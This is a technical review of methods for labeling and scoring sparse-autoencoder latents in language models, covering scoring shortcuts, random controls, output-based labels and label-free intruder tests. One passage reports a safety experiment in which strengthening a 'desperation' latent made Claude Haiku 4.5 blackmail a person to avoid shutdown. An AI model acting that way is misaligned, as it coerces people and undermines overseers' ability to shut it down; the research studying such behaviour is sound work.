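The software marks tokens differently in the two kinds of excerpt. In an activating excerpt, it marks only tokens with at least 30% of the excerpt's strongest activation. To decide how many tokens to mark in each inactive excerpt, it takes the average number of active tokens in the activating excerpts, including weakly active tokens, and rounds up. As a result, inactive excerpts have 3.6 marks on average and activating excerpts have 1.9.

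A rule that only counts marks can exploit this. Let P(k) be the share of activating excerpts with k marks and Q(k) the share of inactive excerpts with k marks. The best balanced accuracy that any such rule can reach is

½ × (1 + D), where D = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

If the two distributions are the same, D is 0 and counting marks is no better than guessing. For one GPT-2 latent, every activating excerpt had one mark and every inactive excerpt had two, so D was 1 and all 25 answers from counting were right.

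The next table compares rules that ignore the label with language models that read it. The first three rows give balanced accuracy and the last gives correlations.

| Test data | Rule that ignores the label | Rule | Model with the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 | Count the marks | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Neuronpedia fuzzing, GPT-2 | Check whether the middle token is marked | 0.98 | 0.84 |
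| Neuronpedia fuzzing, Gemma 2 2B | Count the marks | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| OpenAI simulation, GPT-2 XL neurons | Predict activity in the first five excerpts listed | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The middle-token rule works because the software cuts each activating excerpt around its strongest activation, which falls on the ninth of the 17 tokens in 91% of cases. The rule for OpenAI's data works because the files list the five most strongly activating excerpts first. The counting rule is given the number of marks in the inactive excerpts, which helps it somewhat. A version without that information still reached 0.90 on 500 further GPT-2 latents, compared with 0.84 for the models. On the Gemma data, which cover only 12 latents, its advantage over the models was not clear.

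Newer software has a similar flaw. The current version of EleutherAI's pipeline marks the 25th of 32 tokens in every inactive excerpt, but in only 4% of activating ones. Checking only whether that token is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.98. SAEBench avoids the problem because its excerpts have no marks.

These figures show how much of the score a rule could get from the cues, but they don't show how much language models rely on them. To test this, the study marked the inactive excerpts in the same pattern as the activating ones. Both rules' scores fell to about 0.50, but Llama 3.1 70B's original score of 0.86 changed by only 0.001. None of this scorer's measured performance seems to come from the cues, so removing them would leave the unlabeled share about the same.

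Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted activating excerpts 24 percentage points less often when their middle token had no mark. It might have been using the mark as a cue, or those excerpts might have been harder. Scorers trained on data with this cue, like the small one described earlier, are more likely to use it.

A commercial model called Jev got simulation scores 0.08 higher on 17-token excerpts than on 64-token ones, while centering the excerpts on the activation made almost no difference. The study proposes, as a minimum standard, that a scorer given the right label should beat the best rule that ignores the label, and that the same scorer given another latent's label should not. On 64-token excerpts cut at random positions, Jev averaged 0.33 with the right labels and 0.01 with shuffled ones, and a rule that predicts the middle token scored close to zero.

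### Random networks and partly random SAEs

Researchers can also check a test by applying it to latents that should have little to describe. Paulo and colleagues used an SAE with random weights as this kind of control. Two later studies randomized other parts of the system and got much higher scores.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs as usual but on randomized Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead used a trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and restricted what the SAE could learn.

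| Study | Language model | SAE | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Trained | All weights random | Median fuzzing score 0.55, against 0.76 for a trained SAE |
| Heap and colleagues | Random weights | Trained | Fuzzing scores similar to those for the trained model |
| Heap and colleagues | Trained, with random noise as input | Trained | Close to guessing |
| Korznikov and colleagues | Trained | Decoder kept near its random start, encoder trained | Mean detection score 0.87, against 0.90 for a trained SAE |
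| Korznikov and colleagues | Trained | Encoder directions random, the rest trained | About 30% of latents above 0.7 |

Heap and colleagues tried three kinds of random model: one with its weights from before training, one with new random weights throughout, and one that kept only its trained token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B labeled and scored 100 latents. The scores for random and trained models overlapped for Pythia-6.9B but differed more for the smaller models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had found that scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

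These scores do not prove that the labels are meaningless. A model with random weights has learned nothing about language, but as Heap and colleagues point out, it still carries information about its input. If an input x is a sparse combination of directions, x = Az, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WA)z. The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active. An SAE can therefore find a latent for a particular token even after the token has passed through random layers, and that latent is easy to label because the token is easy to name.

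One latent in an untrained Pythia model fires on "papers" in phrases about abrasive papers, proofreading and vehicle documents. A label naming the word would be correct, although the latent doesn't track the word's meaning. The noise control also suggests that labels can score well just by identifying tokens. It replaced every token with a new random list of numbers each time the token occurred, so the network received no consistent signal for any token, and the scores fell to about chance.

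To measure how far a latent depends on particular tokens, Heap and colleagues used entropy:

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

Here p_v is the share of the latent's total activation, across its strongest exemplars, that falls on token v. The entropy H is zero if the latent fires on only one token, and rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. H was generally low for the random models. For the trained models it rose in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and a high score. Those latents respond to many different words that a single label describes, and they are better evidence of learned concepts than the average score is.

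A low unlabeled share therefore doesn't show that the latents represent anything the model learned in training. This doesn't mean that the latents of trained models are artifacts or that their labels are wrong. If the question is whether words can predict when a latent fires, the label "the word 'papers'" counts as a success. A researcher who wants to count learned concepts would have to report single-token latents separately.

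Even in a random network, a latent can score low because the explainer wrote a poor label. Another latent fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer labeled it as people or entities that possess something or have authority over it, when the label "Stark" would have been enough.

The result of Korznikov and colleagues needs a different interpretation, because their language model was fully trained. GPT-4o mini labeled 200 latents per SAE, using up to 15 of each latent's strongest exemplars, then judged 50 activating and 50 random inactive excerpts per latent. In the SAE version that scored 0.87 (0.88 in another part of the paper), each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. The encoder, which determines when a latent fires, was trained without that constraint. Labels describe when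 latents fire, so it isn't surprising that these labels worked.

The decoder was also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, whereas two unrelated directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the restricted SAE has practically no chance of matching a given concept's direction exactly, but its decoder directions can still move much closer to that concept's direction.

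When they fixed the encoder's directions at random instead, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. The test can therefore detect random activation patterns, though nearly a third of them would still pass a threshold of 0.7. The results support the conclusion that a high label score is poor evidence that the model uses the decoder directions. The 0.03 gap is uncertain because it comes from a single run. If scores vary among latents about as much as Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores did, the gap is only about two standard errors.

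### Latents that miss matching text

The tests so far measure whether a label fits the excerpts that activate a latent and not the others, but not how reliably the latent fires on the kind of text it seems to represent. For example, a latent's exemplars may all be harmful requests even though it fails to fire on half of all harmful requests. A standard test would hardly reveal this, because the latent fires on every activating excerpt by definition, and few of the random inactive excerpts contain harmful requests.

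Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, call this reliability sensitivity. They measure it without a label:

1. Collect 15 excerpts that activate the latent, each with ten tokens on either side of the active token.
2. Have GPT-4.1 mini write ten new texts that resemble them.
3. Run the new texts through the language model and record the fraction that activate the latent.

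Leaving out the label matters because when a text written from a label fails to activate the latent, the label may be wrong, as with the Dart latent, or the latent may miss text it ought to respond to. In early trials, adding an automated label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the latent, which the authors attribute to vague labels.

Most latents had high sensitivity. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with about 1 million latents, the average was roughly 0.86. Of 1,347 latents with an SAEBench score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 (2%) at 0.2 or less. Each latent was tested on only ten texts, and one with a true sensitivity of 0.8 would score 0.5 or lower about 3% of the time. Chance therefore accounts for some of the 82, but it can't explain the 23 that scored 0.2 or less.

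Flaws in the new texts did not explain the failures either. People compared 62 of the new texts that had failed to activate their latent with real exemplars, without knowing which were which, and rated 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% for text that had activated the latent.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with 1 million. One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general latent doesn't fire on some relevant inputs because a more specific latent represents them instead. For example, a mathematics latent may not fire on algebra if there is a separate algebra latent. The label "mathematics" would then describe the exemplars well but predict poorly when the latent fires. The algebra texts may also be among the hard negatives, because the algebra latent could well have a similar direction to the mathematics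 latent.

These results suggest that most failures of label-based generation come from the labels. In He and colleagues' study, fewer than half of the texts written from the best labels activated their latents, compared with more than 85% of the texts written from exemplars in Tian and colleagues' study. The studies used different SAEs, and Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the latents in their largest SAEs because they fired too rarely or stopped firing when the excerpts were shortened. But differences between the latents are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

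### How far the unlabeled share moves

Hard negatives probably have the largest effect. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* gives only average scores, so estimating the share of latents left unlabeled requires an assumption about how the scores are spread. If the AUCs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.14, similar to the spread of Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing scores, then at a pass mark of 0.70 Qwen's labels would leave about 26% of latents unlabeled on random negatives and about 57% on hard ones.

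Adding a sensitivity requirement changes the unlabeled share much less. Tian and colleagues had 2,061 latents left after the exclusions, and about 35% of them were unlabeled at a pass mark of 0.9. Also requiring a sensitivity above 0.5 would raise this to 39%. If the excluded latents counted as unlabeled, the share would be about 87% with or without the sensitivity requirement.

The random controls don't change any score, but they are a reason to raise the pass mark, which also raises the unlabeled share. At a pass mark of 0.7, about 70% of the latents with random encoder directions would be unlabeled, so a trained SAE with 60% unlabeled at the same mark would be only slightly better than one whose latents fire on random patterns.

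The latents that fail only on hard negatives may still be describable. The explainers in that study were given only activating excerpts, which didn't show where each pattern stopped. They might have written narrower labels that passed if they had also been given some of the hard negatives. The lower unlabeled share on random negatives is no more reliable as a measure of the latents. If a study reports that 10% of latents are unlabeled on a test with random negatives, the other 90% could have precise labels or labels that name little more than a topic.

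## Labels that describe what a latent does to the output

All the tests so far concern the text that activates a latent. But an active latent also affects what the model writes next, and some latents are much easier to describe by the words they promote than by the text that activates them. A pipeline that uses only activating text may leave these latents unlabeled even though a simple label exists.

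### A latent that promotes words about reputation

Paulo and colleagues found a latent in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that is easier to describe by its effect on the output. Strengthening it makes the model write words associated with reputation, but the text that activates the latent has no simple description. Its detection score is 0.60, so it counts as unlabeled if the pass mark is any higher than that.

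The latent is active where words about reputation are likely to come next, but the sentences leading up to them may share no vocabulary or subject. The Pythia latent that promotes "her" and "she" poses the same problem. An explainer given the promoted words needs only to detect that they are related.

Detection is a poor test of labels that describe a latent's effect on the output. Parkhamchuk and Payne judged 7 of their 50 latents to be output-centric. For one of these, an expert wrote that the latent anticipates words related to applications. The expert's label scored 55% on detection, while the pipeline's label, which described the activating text, scored 85.5%.

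### How intervention scoring works

Paulo and colleagues therefore designed a test, intervention scoring, that measures how well a label matches the change in the model's output when they alter the latent. It has seven steps:

1. Sample 40 passages of 64 tokens that activate the latent, with equal numbers from each fifth of the activation range. Ten are for writing the label and 30 for testing it.
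2. Cut each passage off at the first token where the latent is active, so that the latent has had no effect on the text before that point.
3. Add the latent's direction to the model's activations at that token and at every token the model then writes.
4. Adjust the size of the addition until the model's next-token probabilities have changed by a chosen amount.
5. Show an explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, the ten passages and the tokens whose probabilities rose most. It writes a short label for what the latent promotes.
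6. Have the model continue each test passage by up to eight tokens, once with the addition and once without.
7. Give each text to a scorer, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of". Record the probability that the label comes next.

The score is the average increase in the log probability of the label:

S = E_x [ E_i log p(z | i) − E_g log p(z | g) ]

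Here x is a test passage, z is the label, i is text generated with the addition and g is text generated without it. E is an average, though Paulo and colleagues generated only one text of each kind per passage.

Suppose the scorer gives the label "reputation" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after ordinary text and 1 in 200 after altered text. That passage adds the difference in log probability, log 5 or about 1.6, to the average. Subtracting the log probability after ordinary text matters because some labels are common phrases that would be fairly likely after any text, and some passages are already about the label's subject.

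### Why the push needs a fixed strength

Adding a large enough multiple of almost any direction to a model's activations can make that direction look meaningful, because it can force the model to write the same few words whatever the prompt. A label naming those words would then score very well. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which strongly amplifying a latent related to buying made the model write little except "purchase" over and over.

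Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents only at the same strength, which they define as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's ordinary next-token probabilities p and its altered ones q:

KL = Σ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. For each latent, a search adjusts the addition until the KL divergence is within about 10% of the target.

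Suppose words about reputation normally have a combined probability of 1%, and the push raises it by taking probability proportionally from all other words. A KL divergence of 0.25 would then correspond to an increase to about 26%, 0.5 to 42%, and 1 to 65%. If a direction spread the same amount of change over hundreds of unrelated tokens, the explainer would have no common theme to summarize.

Two controls support this reasoning and show that the objection doesn't explain the scores, at least on average. One used an SAE with 131,072 random directions, and the other gave each latent a label written for a different latent. Both scored lower than the real latents with their own labels, and the gap between real and random latents grew as the pushes got stronger. Random directions had no describable effect even in late layers, where almost any change reaches the output directly.

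Holding the KL divergence fixed also means that a latent that normally has a tiny effect gets a larger push than one with a big effect. The test therefore measures what a direction can do to the output, which may be more than the latent does at its usual strength.

### Output labels for latents that fail on context

Paulo and colleagues expected that some latents score badly on ordinary tests because their effects on the output are easier to describe than the contexts that activate them. At layer 32, they found a slight negative correlation between the fuzzing score of a latent's input-based label and the intervention score of its output-based label.

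The pattern did not hold in early layers, where intervention scores were low for nearly all latents and so correlated little with fuzzing scores. Intervention scores rose in later layers, probably because those layers are closer to the output. At layer 41, the last, the correlation was again weak, and the paper does not explain why. Fuzzing and detection scores are also lowest in the earliest layers, so output labels are least helpful in the same layers where input labels most often fail.

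Because the correlation is slight, knowing that a latent failed on fuzzing barely changes the odds that an output label would work for it. Many latents with low fuzzing scores had effects that the explainer could describe, so a failed input-based label is weak evidence that a latent has no describable role.

Paulo and colleagues do not report how many of these latents an output label recovers. If u is the unlabeled share on an input test and w is the fraction of those failures that pass an output test, the share left after both tests is

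u(1 − w)

With u at 25%, the remaining share would be 22.5% if w is 10% and 15% if w is 40%. Estimating w requires a pass mark for intervention scores, which the paper doesn't set. The pass mark could be, for example, the score that only 5% of the shuffled labels reach.

### Labels written from promoted tokens

Intervention scoring requires many runs of the model for each latent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two cheaper sources of evidence about a latent's effect. One, vocabulary projection, takes a single matrix multiplication:

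w = W_U · LayerNorm(d_i)

The model uses the matrix W_U to turn its final activations into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Just before this step, it rescales the activations with LayerNorm. The explainer, GPT-4o mini, receives the 50 tokens with the highest values in w and the 50 with the lowest. The calculation is less accurate for early layers because it skips all the layers between the latent and the output.

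The other method, token change, runs the model on 32 random passages with the latent set to a high value and averages the change in each token's logit. The explainer receives the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label in two ways. For the input test, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five sentences that should activate the latent and five that should not, and the label passed if the latent's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, they had the model continue three openings, such as "I think", with the latent pushed up or down at KL divergences of 0.25 and 0.5. They repeated this with two other random latents. GPT-4o mini then read the label and picked which of the three sets of text it matched, so chance accuracy was one third.

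The other two latents get pushes of the same strength, so strange text alone doesn't help the judge choose. Another run on 800 Gemma 2 2B latents, with KL divergences of 0.5 and 1, gave similar results but more broken text.

The table shows the percentage of labels that passed for two sets of SAEs, with margins of error of two to three points. One set covers Llama's MLP layers, which process each token separately. The other covers GPT-2's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result.

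| Evidence given to the explainer | Llama 3.1 8B, input test | Llama 3.1 8B, output test | GPT-2, input test | GPT-2, output test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activating text | 56% | 50% | 44% | 44% |
| Vocabulary projection | 20% | 48% | 24% | 43% |
| Token change | 25% | 53% | 25% | 43% |
| All three | 63% | 52% | 60% | 47% |

On the input test, promoted tokens work poorly in place of activating text but help when combined with it. Giving the explainer all three kinds of evidence lowers the share of latents that fail the test from 44% to 37% for Llama and from 56% to 40% for GPT-2. Some of this gain may come from longer labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer, more informative label gives the sentence writer more chances to include an activating token, and one such token is enough.

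On the output test, labels written from promoted tokens do no better than ordinary labels for GPT-2, and the difference for Llama is small. The paper reports a clearer advantage in its main results, which include SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The best labels there passed about 66% of the time on residual-stream latents. Allowing for guesses, a 66% pass rate means the judge recognized the effect for about half of the latents, and a 50% pass rate means about a quarter.

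Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read the labels of 100 Gemma latents that had passed both tests. The input-based and output-based labels were similar for 41 latents. For 23, the promoted tokens expressed a broader concept than the activating text, and for another 23, the two labels described different aspects that made sense together. The labels of the remaining 13 had no clear connection. One latent activates on text about business competition and promotes words about war, as in "trade war" and "bidding war", so a label based only on its inputs or only on its outputs would be incomplete.

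The promoted tokens can also help activate latents that never fire on a text collection. For 1,850 Gemma latents that Neuronpedia lists as dead, the researchers used the output-based labels and the tokens behind them to write up to 1,600 prompts per latent. At least one prompt activated 576 of the latents (31%), 491 in the residual stream and 85 in MLP layers. A prompt with a single ordinary token was usually enough. With so many attempts, one activation is weak evidence of a meaningful pattern, but it shows that the latent isn't permanently inactive.

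Both methods depend on tokens in the model's vocabulary, so they may fail on a latent that tracks something like position in the text, which no set of promoted words would express.

### Joining the two descriptions

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) presents an agent called DAFI that writes three labels for each latent. The first describes what activates the latent, the second what it promotes, and the third how the two are related. DAFI tests all three and revises the ones that fail, for up to ten rounds.

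Its input test uses prompts that should activate the latent and closely related prompts that should not, and the label must be right on at least 80% of each. For the output test, the agent strengthens the latent in text where it is already active and collects up to 30 tokens whose logits rose and 30 whose logits fell. The score is

S_out = (C − P) / T

The score is (C − P)/T, where T is the total rise among the promoted tokens, C is the part of that rise on tokens that fit the label, and P is the total fall on suppressed tokens that fit it. Suppose a latent raises "cute" by 4, "lovely" by 3 and unrelated tokens by 3, and lowers "fierce" by 1. The label "affectionate words" scores 7/10, or 0.7. A vaguer label such as "words describing animals" might also fit "fierce", which would reduce its score to 0.6. The pass mark is 0.5. The third label needs at least 4 out of 5 from a language model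 that judges whether the evidence supports the connection.

Liu and colleagues ran the agent on 250 latents from five layers of Gemma 2 2B, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as both labeler and judge. Only 20 latents (8%) passed all three tests at the first attempt, but 200 (80%) passed after revision, so the unlabeled share by this standard fell from 92% to 20%. Output labels improved most, from an average score of 0.33 to 0.70.

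The agent also improved after it had worked on 120 latents and could reuse notes on what had succeeded. Its pass rate on 50 held-out latents rose from 58% to 92%, so the unlabeled share fell from 42% to 8% with the same model and tests.

These pass rates are probably somewhat too high. The agent revises to improve the same scores that decide whether it passes, and it keeps its best round. It also stops once it passes every test, so many scores are probably just above the pass marks. Raising the output pass mark from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the pass rate from 80% to 63%, while reducing it to 0.4 raises the rate only to 81%. If the third label must score 5 out of 5, only 16% of latents pass. The choice of judge matters less on the output side, where GPT-5.6-Sol agreed with 87% of DeepSeek's pass decisions.

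DAFI's labels averaged 0.67 on the output test for 100 of the latents, compared with 0.28 for labels from the token-change method of Gur-Arieh and colleagues. The test favors DAFI because it measures effects in text that activates the latent, whereas token change uses random passages. DAFI also used about 160 times as many tokens per latent.

For 215 of the 250 latents, both the input label and the output label passed. The two labels described the same concept in only 29% of these cases. In 64%, the concepts were different but related. For example, one latent is active on words about tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another is active on trucks and promotes words such as "freight" and "loading". In the remaining 7%, Liu and colleagues could find no connection. One of those latents is active on "progress" and promotes British English forms such as "whilst".

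An input label for the truck latent would still give a fair idea of its effect, so input labels do not mislead for all of the 71% with different concepts. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Two researchers who independently sorted 40 latents agreed on 70% of them.

Liu and colleagues don't report how many latents failed the input test but passed the output test. Since 215 of the 250 latents passed both, that number is at most 35 (14%). An agent that writes good input labels leaves few failed latents for output labels to recover.

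### Labels that fail when researchers change the latent

Output evidence also matters for latents that already count as labeled, because a label can predict when a unit is active and still be a poor guide to what happens if a researcher changes it. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested the labels that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 neurons. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues' summary, the neurons lacked causal influence on the concepts named in their labels.

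The same can happen to labels that take promoted tokens into account. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two latents from a cross-layer transcoder, another relative of the SAE. Both are active on the word "green" in a question about the color of grass, and they promote tokens related to green. Suppressing one changes the model's answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other has no effect.

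The two latents differ in which later latents they influence. The one that changed the answer is connected to latents for naming colors, including one that makes the model say "green". The other is connected mostly to latents for hex codes, the six-character codes that represent colors in web pages. When the researchers asked for the hex code of green and suppressed this second latent, the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue. This second latent therefore affects the output, but only on a kind of prompt you wouldn't expect from its usual description.

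To test whether such connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a particular prompt when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group from most to least likely to be that one. The table gives the average position of the right latent, where 0 means always first and random ranking would give 0.5.

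| Information about each latent | Average position of the right latent |
|---|---|
| Activating text | 0.457 |
| Activating text and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating text and connected latents | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With activating text alone, the ranking was barely better than chance, and promoted tokens added almost nothing. This is partly because the groups were chosen to contain only latents that looked alike on those two measures. Connected latents helped more, but ten groups are too few for a precise estimate, and even the best ranking was often wrong.

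Anthropic also tried the approach on a safety test in which an AI assistant, about to be shut down, could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to do so. Strengthening one of several latents related to desperation made the model resort to blackmail, but strengthening the others did not. That latent's connections had suggested acting on desperation, while the others' connections had suggested only discussing it. The short label "desperation" would fit all of them, so a researcher who relied on it could not tell which one to monitor.

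## Judging a latent without writing a label

A low score can come from the latent, the explainer or the scorer. Some tests help separate these causes by leaving out the label. A judge sees excerpts that activate the latent, and the test measures whether the judge can distinguish them from excerpts that don't. If a latent passes such a test but its label fails detection or fuzzing, the label is more likely to be the problem than the latent.

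The judge still has to notice the pattern, so these tests remove the effect of the wording but not of the judge's ability.

### Finding the intruder

Intruder detection began with word lists. In 2009, Chang and colleagues asked people to find the word that didn't belong among words a program had grouped into one topic. *SPINE* (2017) used the same test on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. People saw four words that ranked high on one dimension, plus an intruder that ranked low on it but high on another.

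Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, two members of the team behind EleutherAI's pipeline, adapted the test to latents in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. Each trial has four steps:

1. Choose one tenth of the latent's activation range at random and draw four activating excerpts of 32 tokens from it.
2. Draw an intruder from text that activates other latents but not this one.
3. Mark the active tokens in the four excerpts, and about the same number of random tokens in the intruder.
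4. Show the judge all five as a numbered list and ask which is the intruder.

The score is the share of trials the judge gets right, averaged over the tenths. Guessing gives 20%.

Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from four SAEs they had trained on SmolLM2 135M, a small language model. They averaged 65% overall and 78% on the strongest activations. One third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. Raising the pass mark from 30% to 80% would therefore increase the share of latents that fail from about 14% to about two thirds. The version published in 2026 covers 105 latents and reports an average of 64%, with the same shares above 80% and below 30%.

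These shares are approximate because each latent had only 10 to 20 human trials. The standard error of a 65% score on 15 trials is about 12 points, so some latents will have landed in the top or bottom group by luck.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did 50 trials per latent, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with human scores. People mostly scored higher than Claude, so a model judge will tend to fail too many latents. Paulo and Belrose welcomed this result because it suggests that models aren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see. A weak judge is much less useful. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 27%, barely above guessing, on latents that people found fairly easy.

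### How coherent a latent has to be

A latent can pass without having a single meaning. Suppose a latent responds equally often to two unrelated subjects, and the judge picks the excerpt that shares its subject with no other, guessing if there are several. If the four activating excerpts are all on one subject or split two and two, the intruder is the only such excerpt, so the judge finds it. Half of the time they split three to one, and the judge has to guess between the intruder and the one activating excerpt on a different subject from the rest. The expected score is 75%. It would be 56% for a latent with three unrelated subjects and 46% for one with four.

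With a pass mark of 50% on intruder detection, a latent with three unrelated subjects would count as coherent, although a short phrase could describe it only by listing them. Passing therefore doesn't guarantee that a better explainer would find a good short label.

Paulo and Belrose also tested whether weak activations resemble strong ones. All five excerpts activated the latent, but the intruder came from a different tenth of the activation range than the other four. Llama 3.1 70B identified the intruder 51% of the time when it was a very weak excerpt among four of the strongest, but only about 13% of the time, which is below chance, when it was a strong excerpt among four weak ones. Perhaps the strong excerpt shows the latent's pattern most clearly, so the judge picks a weak one as the intruder.

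The results rule out the possibility that most latents are simple on-off detectors of one concept, since the score would then be close to 20% in every arrangement. They also fit the earlier finding that labels written from the strongest exemplars miss some of the weaker activations.

### Comparing excerpts by similarity

Intruder detection needs a capable judge, which makes it slow and expensive to run on a whole SAE. Paulo and Belrose's cheaper alternative, example-embedding scoring, works like embedding scoring but uses a set of activating excerpts instead of a label.

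The test takes a new excerpt q, called the query, and uses a small embedding model to compute how much closer it is to N activating excerpts e⁺ than to N inactive ones e⁻:

D(q) = (1/N) × [Σ cos(q, e⁺) − Σ cos(q, e⁻)]

Here cos is the cosine similarity. D should be positive if the query activates the latent and negative if it doesn't. Computing D for many queries of both kinds gives an AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

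The embedding model's scores correlated at only 0.48 with the human intruder scores, compared with 0.84 for Claude's. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the model, which had 22 million parameters, compared whole excerpts and made little use of the marks. The latent that fires on "papers" in unrelated passages would look incoherent on this test, even though its pattern is obvious once the word is marked.

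They later fine-tuned a larger embedding model on marked excerpts from about 300 latents that had scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. Labels still had an indirect influence, because the model learned what counts as similar from latents that explainers could already describe.

A latent's score also depends on the embedding model. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores an image latent by the average similarity of the images that activate it. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, computed this score with three embedding models. The scores were always highest with CLIP, in which even unrelated images have an average similarity of 0.52, and always lowest with DINOv3, in which unrelated images average 0.07. Example-embedding scoring should be less affected,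 because subtracting the similarity to inactive excerpts cancels any similarity common to all pairs.

### The same latents with and without labels

Paulo and Belrose also ran fuzzing and detection on their 56 latents. The table gives the correlations between the label-based scores and the label-free ones.

| | Intruder detection, people | Intruder detection, model | Example embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
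| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

The correlation between fuzzing and detection scores was 0.71. Removing the label therefore changes the ranking of latents about as much as switching from fuzzing to detection does. With 56 latents, each correlation is uncertain by roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

The correlations give a rough estimate of how many latents pass one kind of test and fail the other. If half of the latents fail each test and the scores follow a joint normal distribution, about 12% of all latents would fail fuzzing but pass intruder detection with the model judge, which is nearly a quarter of those that fail fuzzing. About 15% of all latents would fail detection but pass intruder detection, or 30% of those that fail detection. A better label seems most likely to help these latents, though some of them would appear by chance because of noise in the tests.

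By the same calculation, just as many latents would pass the label-based test and fail intruder detection. A label can evidently help a scorer recognize a pattern that a judge misses in four excerpts. *Word Equations* (2020) supports this idea with a test on word embeddings, in which people found the intruding word significantly more often when they saw the dimension's label as a hint.

Tian and colleagues' sensitivity test, which also works without labels, measures how often new texts resembling a latent's exemplars activate it. They looked at eight randomly chosen latents with a sensitivity of at least 0.8 but a label score of 0.6 or less, and found that these tended to be interpretable. A score that low means the judge was wrong about at least six of SAEBench's 14 excerpts. Only four of the excerpts are chosen to activate the latent, so at least two of the errors were on random excerpts,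 which suggests that the labels were misleading as well as incomplete.

### Two pass marks for Boltz-1

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, by Jedryszek and Crook, shows how much the pass mark matters even without labels. Boltz-1 predicts the structure of proteins, which are chains of amino acids (residues). For each of 141 latents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged stretches of 33 residues in 24 to 54 trials.

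The 57% failing share given earlier is based on a binomial test, which 61 latents passed by beating chance. Only 17 reached the study's main pass mark of 0.5, so applying that mark to the same answers from the same judge raises the failing share to 88%. For a latent with the median number of trials, 42, beating chance at the 5% level takes 14 right answers, while reaching 0.5 takes 21.

The 44 latents between the two marks are hard to classify. Chance alone would produce at most about seven significant results among 141 latents, so most of the 44 probably have a pattern that the judge recognizes some of the time. Neither share applies to the whole SAE, because Jedryszek and Crook sampled from a range of fairly low activation frequencies. In an earlier sample of more active latents, they found almost none that were clearly interpretable.

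In an early pilot, a technical fault had produced a far worse result, with every latent scoring close to chance. Jedryszek and Crook became suspicious and tested the judge on 20 latents already known to respond to particular amino acids. It scored 17% on these when its replies were limited to 16 tokens, and 97% when the limit was 512. Without those controls, the pilot would have looked like evidence that the latents had no pattern.

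### Answers on the surface

An intruder can be easy to spot because of how it was marked, just as badly constructed inactive excerpts can be in fuzzing. In the Boltz-1 study, the researchers centered each activating stretch on the latent's strongest activation. If they had marked random residues in the intruder, a rule that picked the stretch with no mark at its center would have been right 80% of the time. They instead copied a real pattern of marks from another stretch, which reduced that rule's accuracy to 20%. Paulo and Belrose marked random tokens, so their test may contain a similar cue if they cut the activating excerpts at a consistent distance from the active token.

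The types of marked residues were a stronger clue to the intruder. A simple rule that compared only these types was right in 36% of trials, slightly more than Claude's 34%, and 16 of the 17 latents that passed with Claude also passed with the rule. In 150 trials, the intruder's most common marked residue matched that of the other four stretches. Claude was right in 15% of these trials, no better than guessing, and in 35% of the other trials of the same latents.

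A latent that fires on one amino acid has a real pattern, so it should pass. But the result shows only that the judge recognized the amino acid, and gives little evidence of whether the latent also depends on the amino acids around it. The same problem arises with text when the intruder is on an unrelated subject, and hard negatives would again make a better test.

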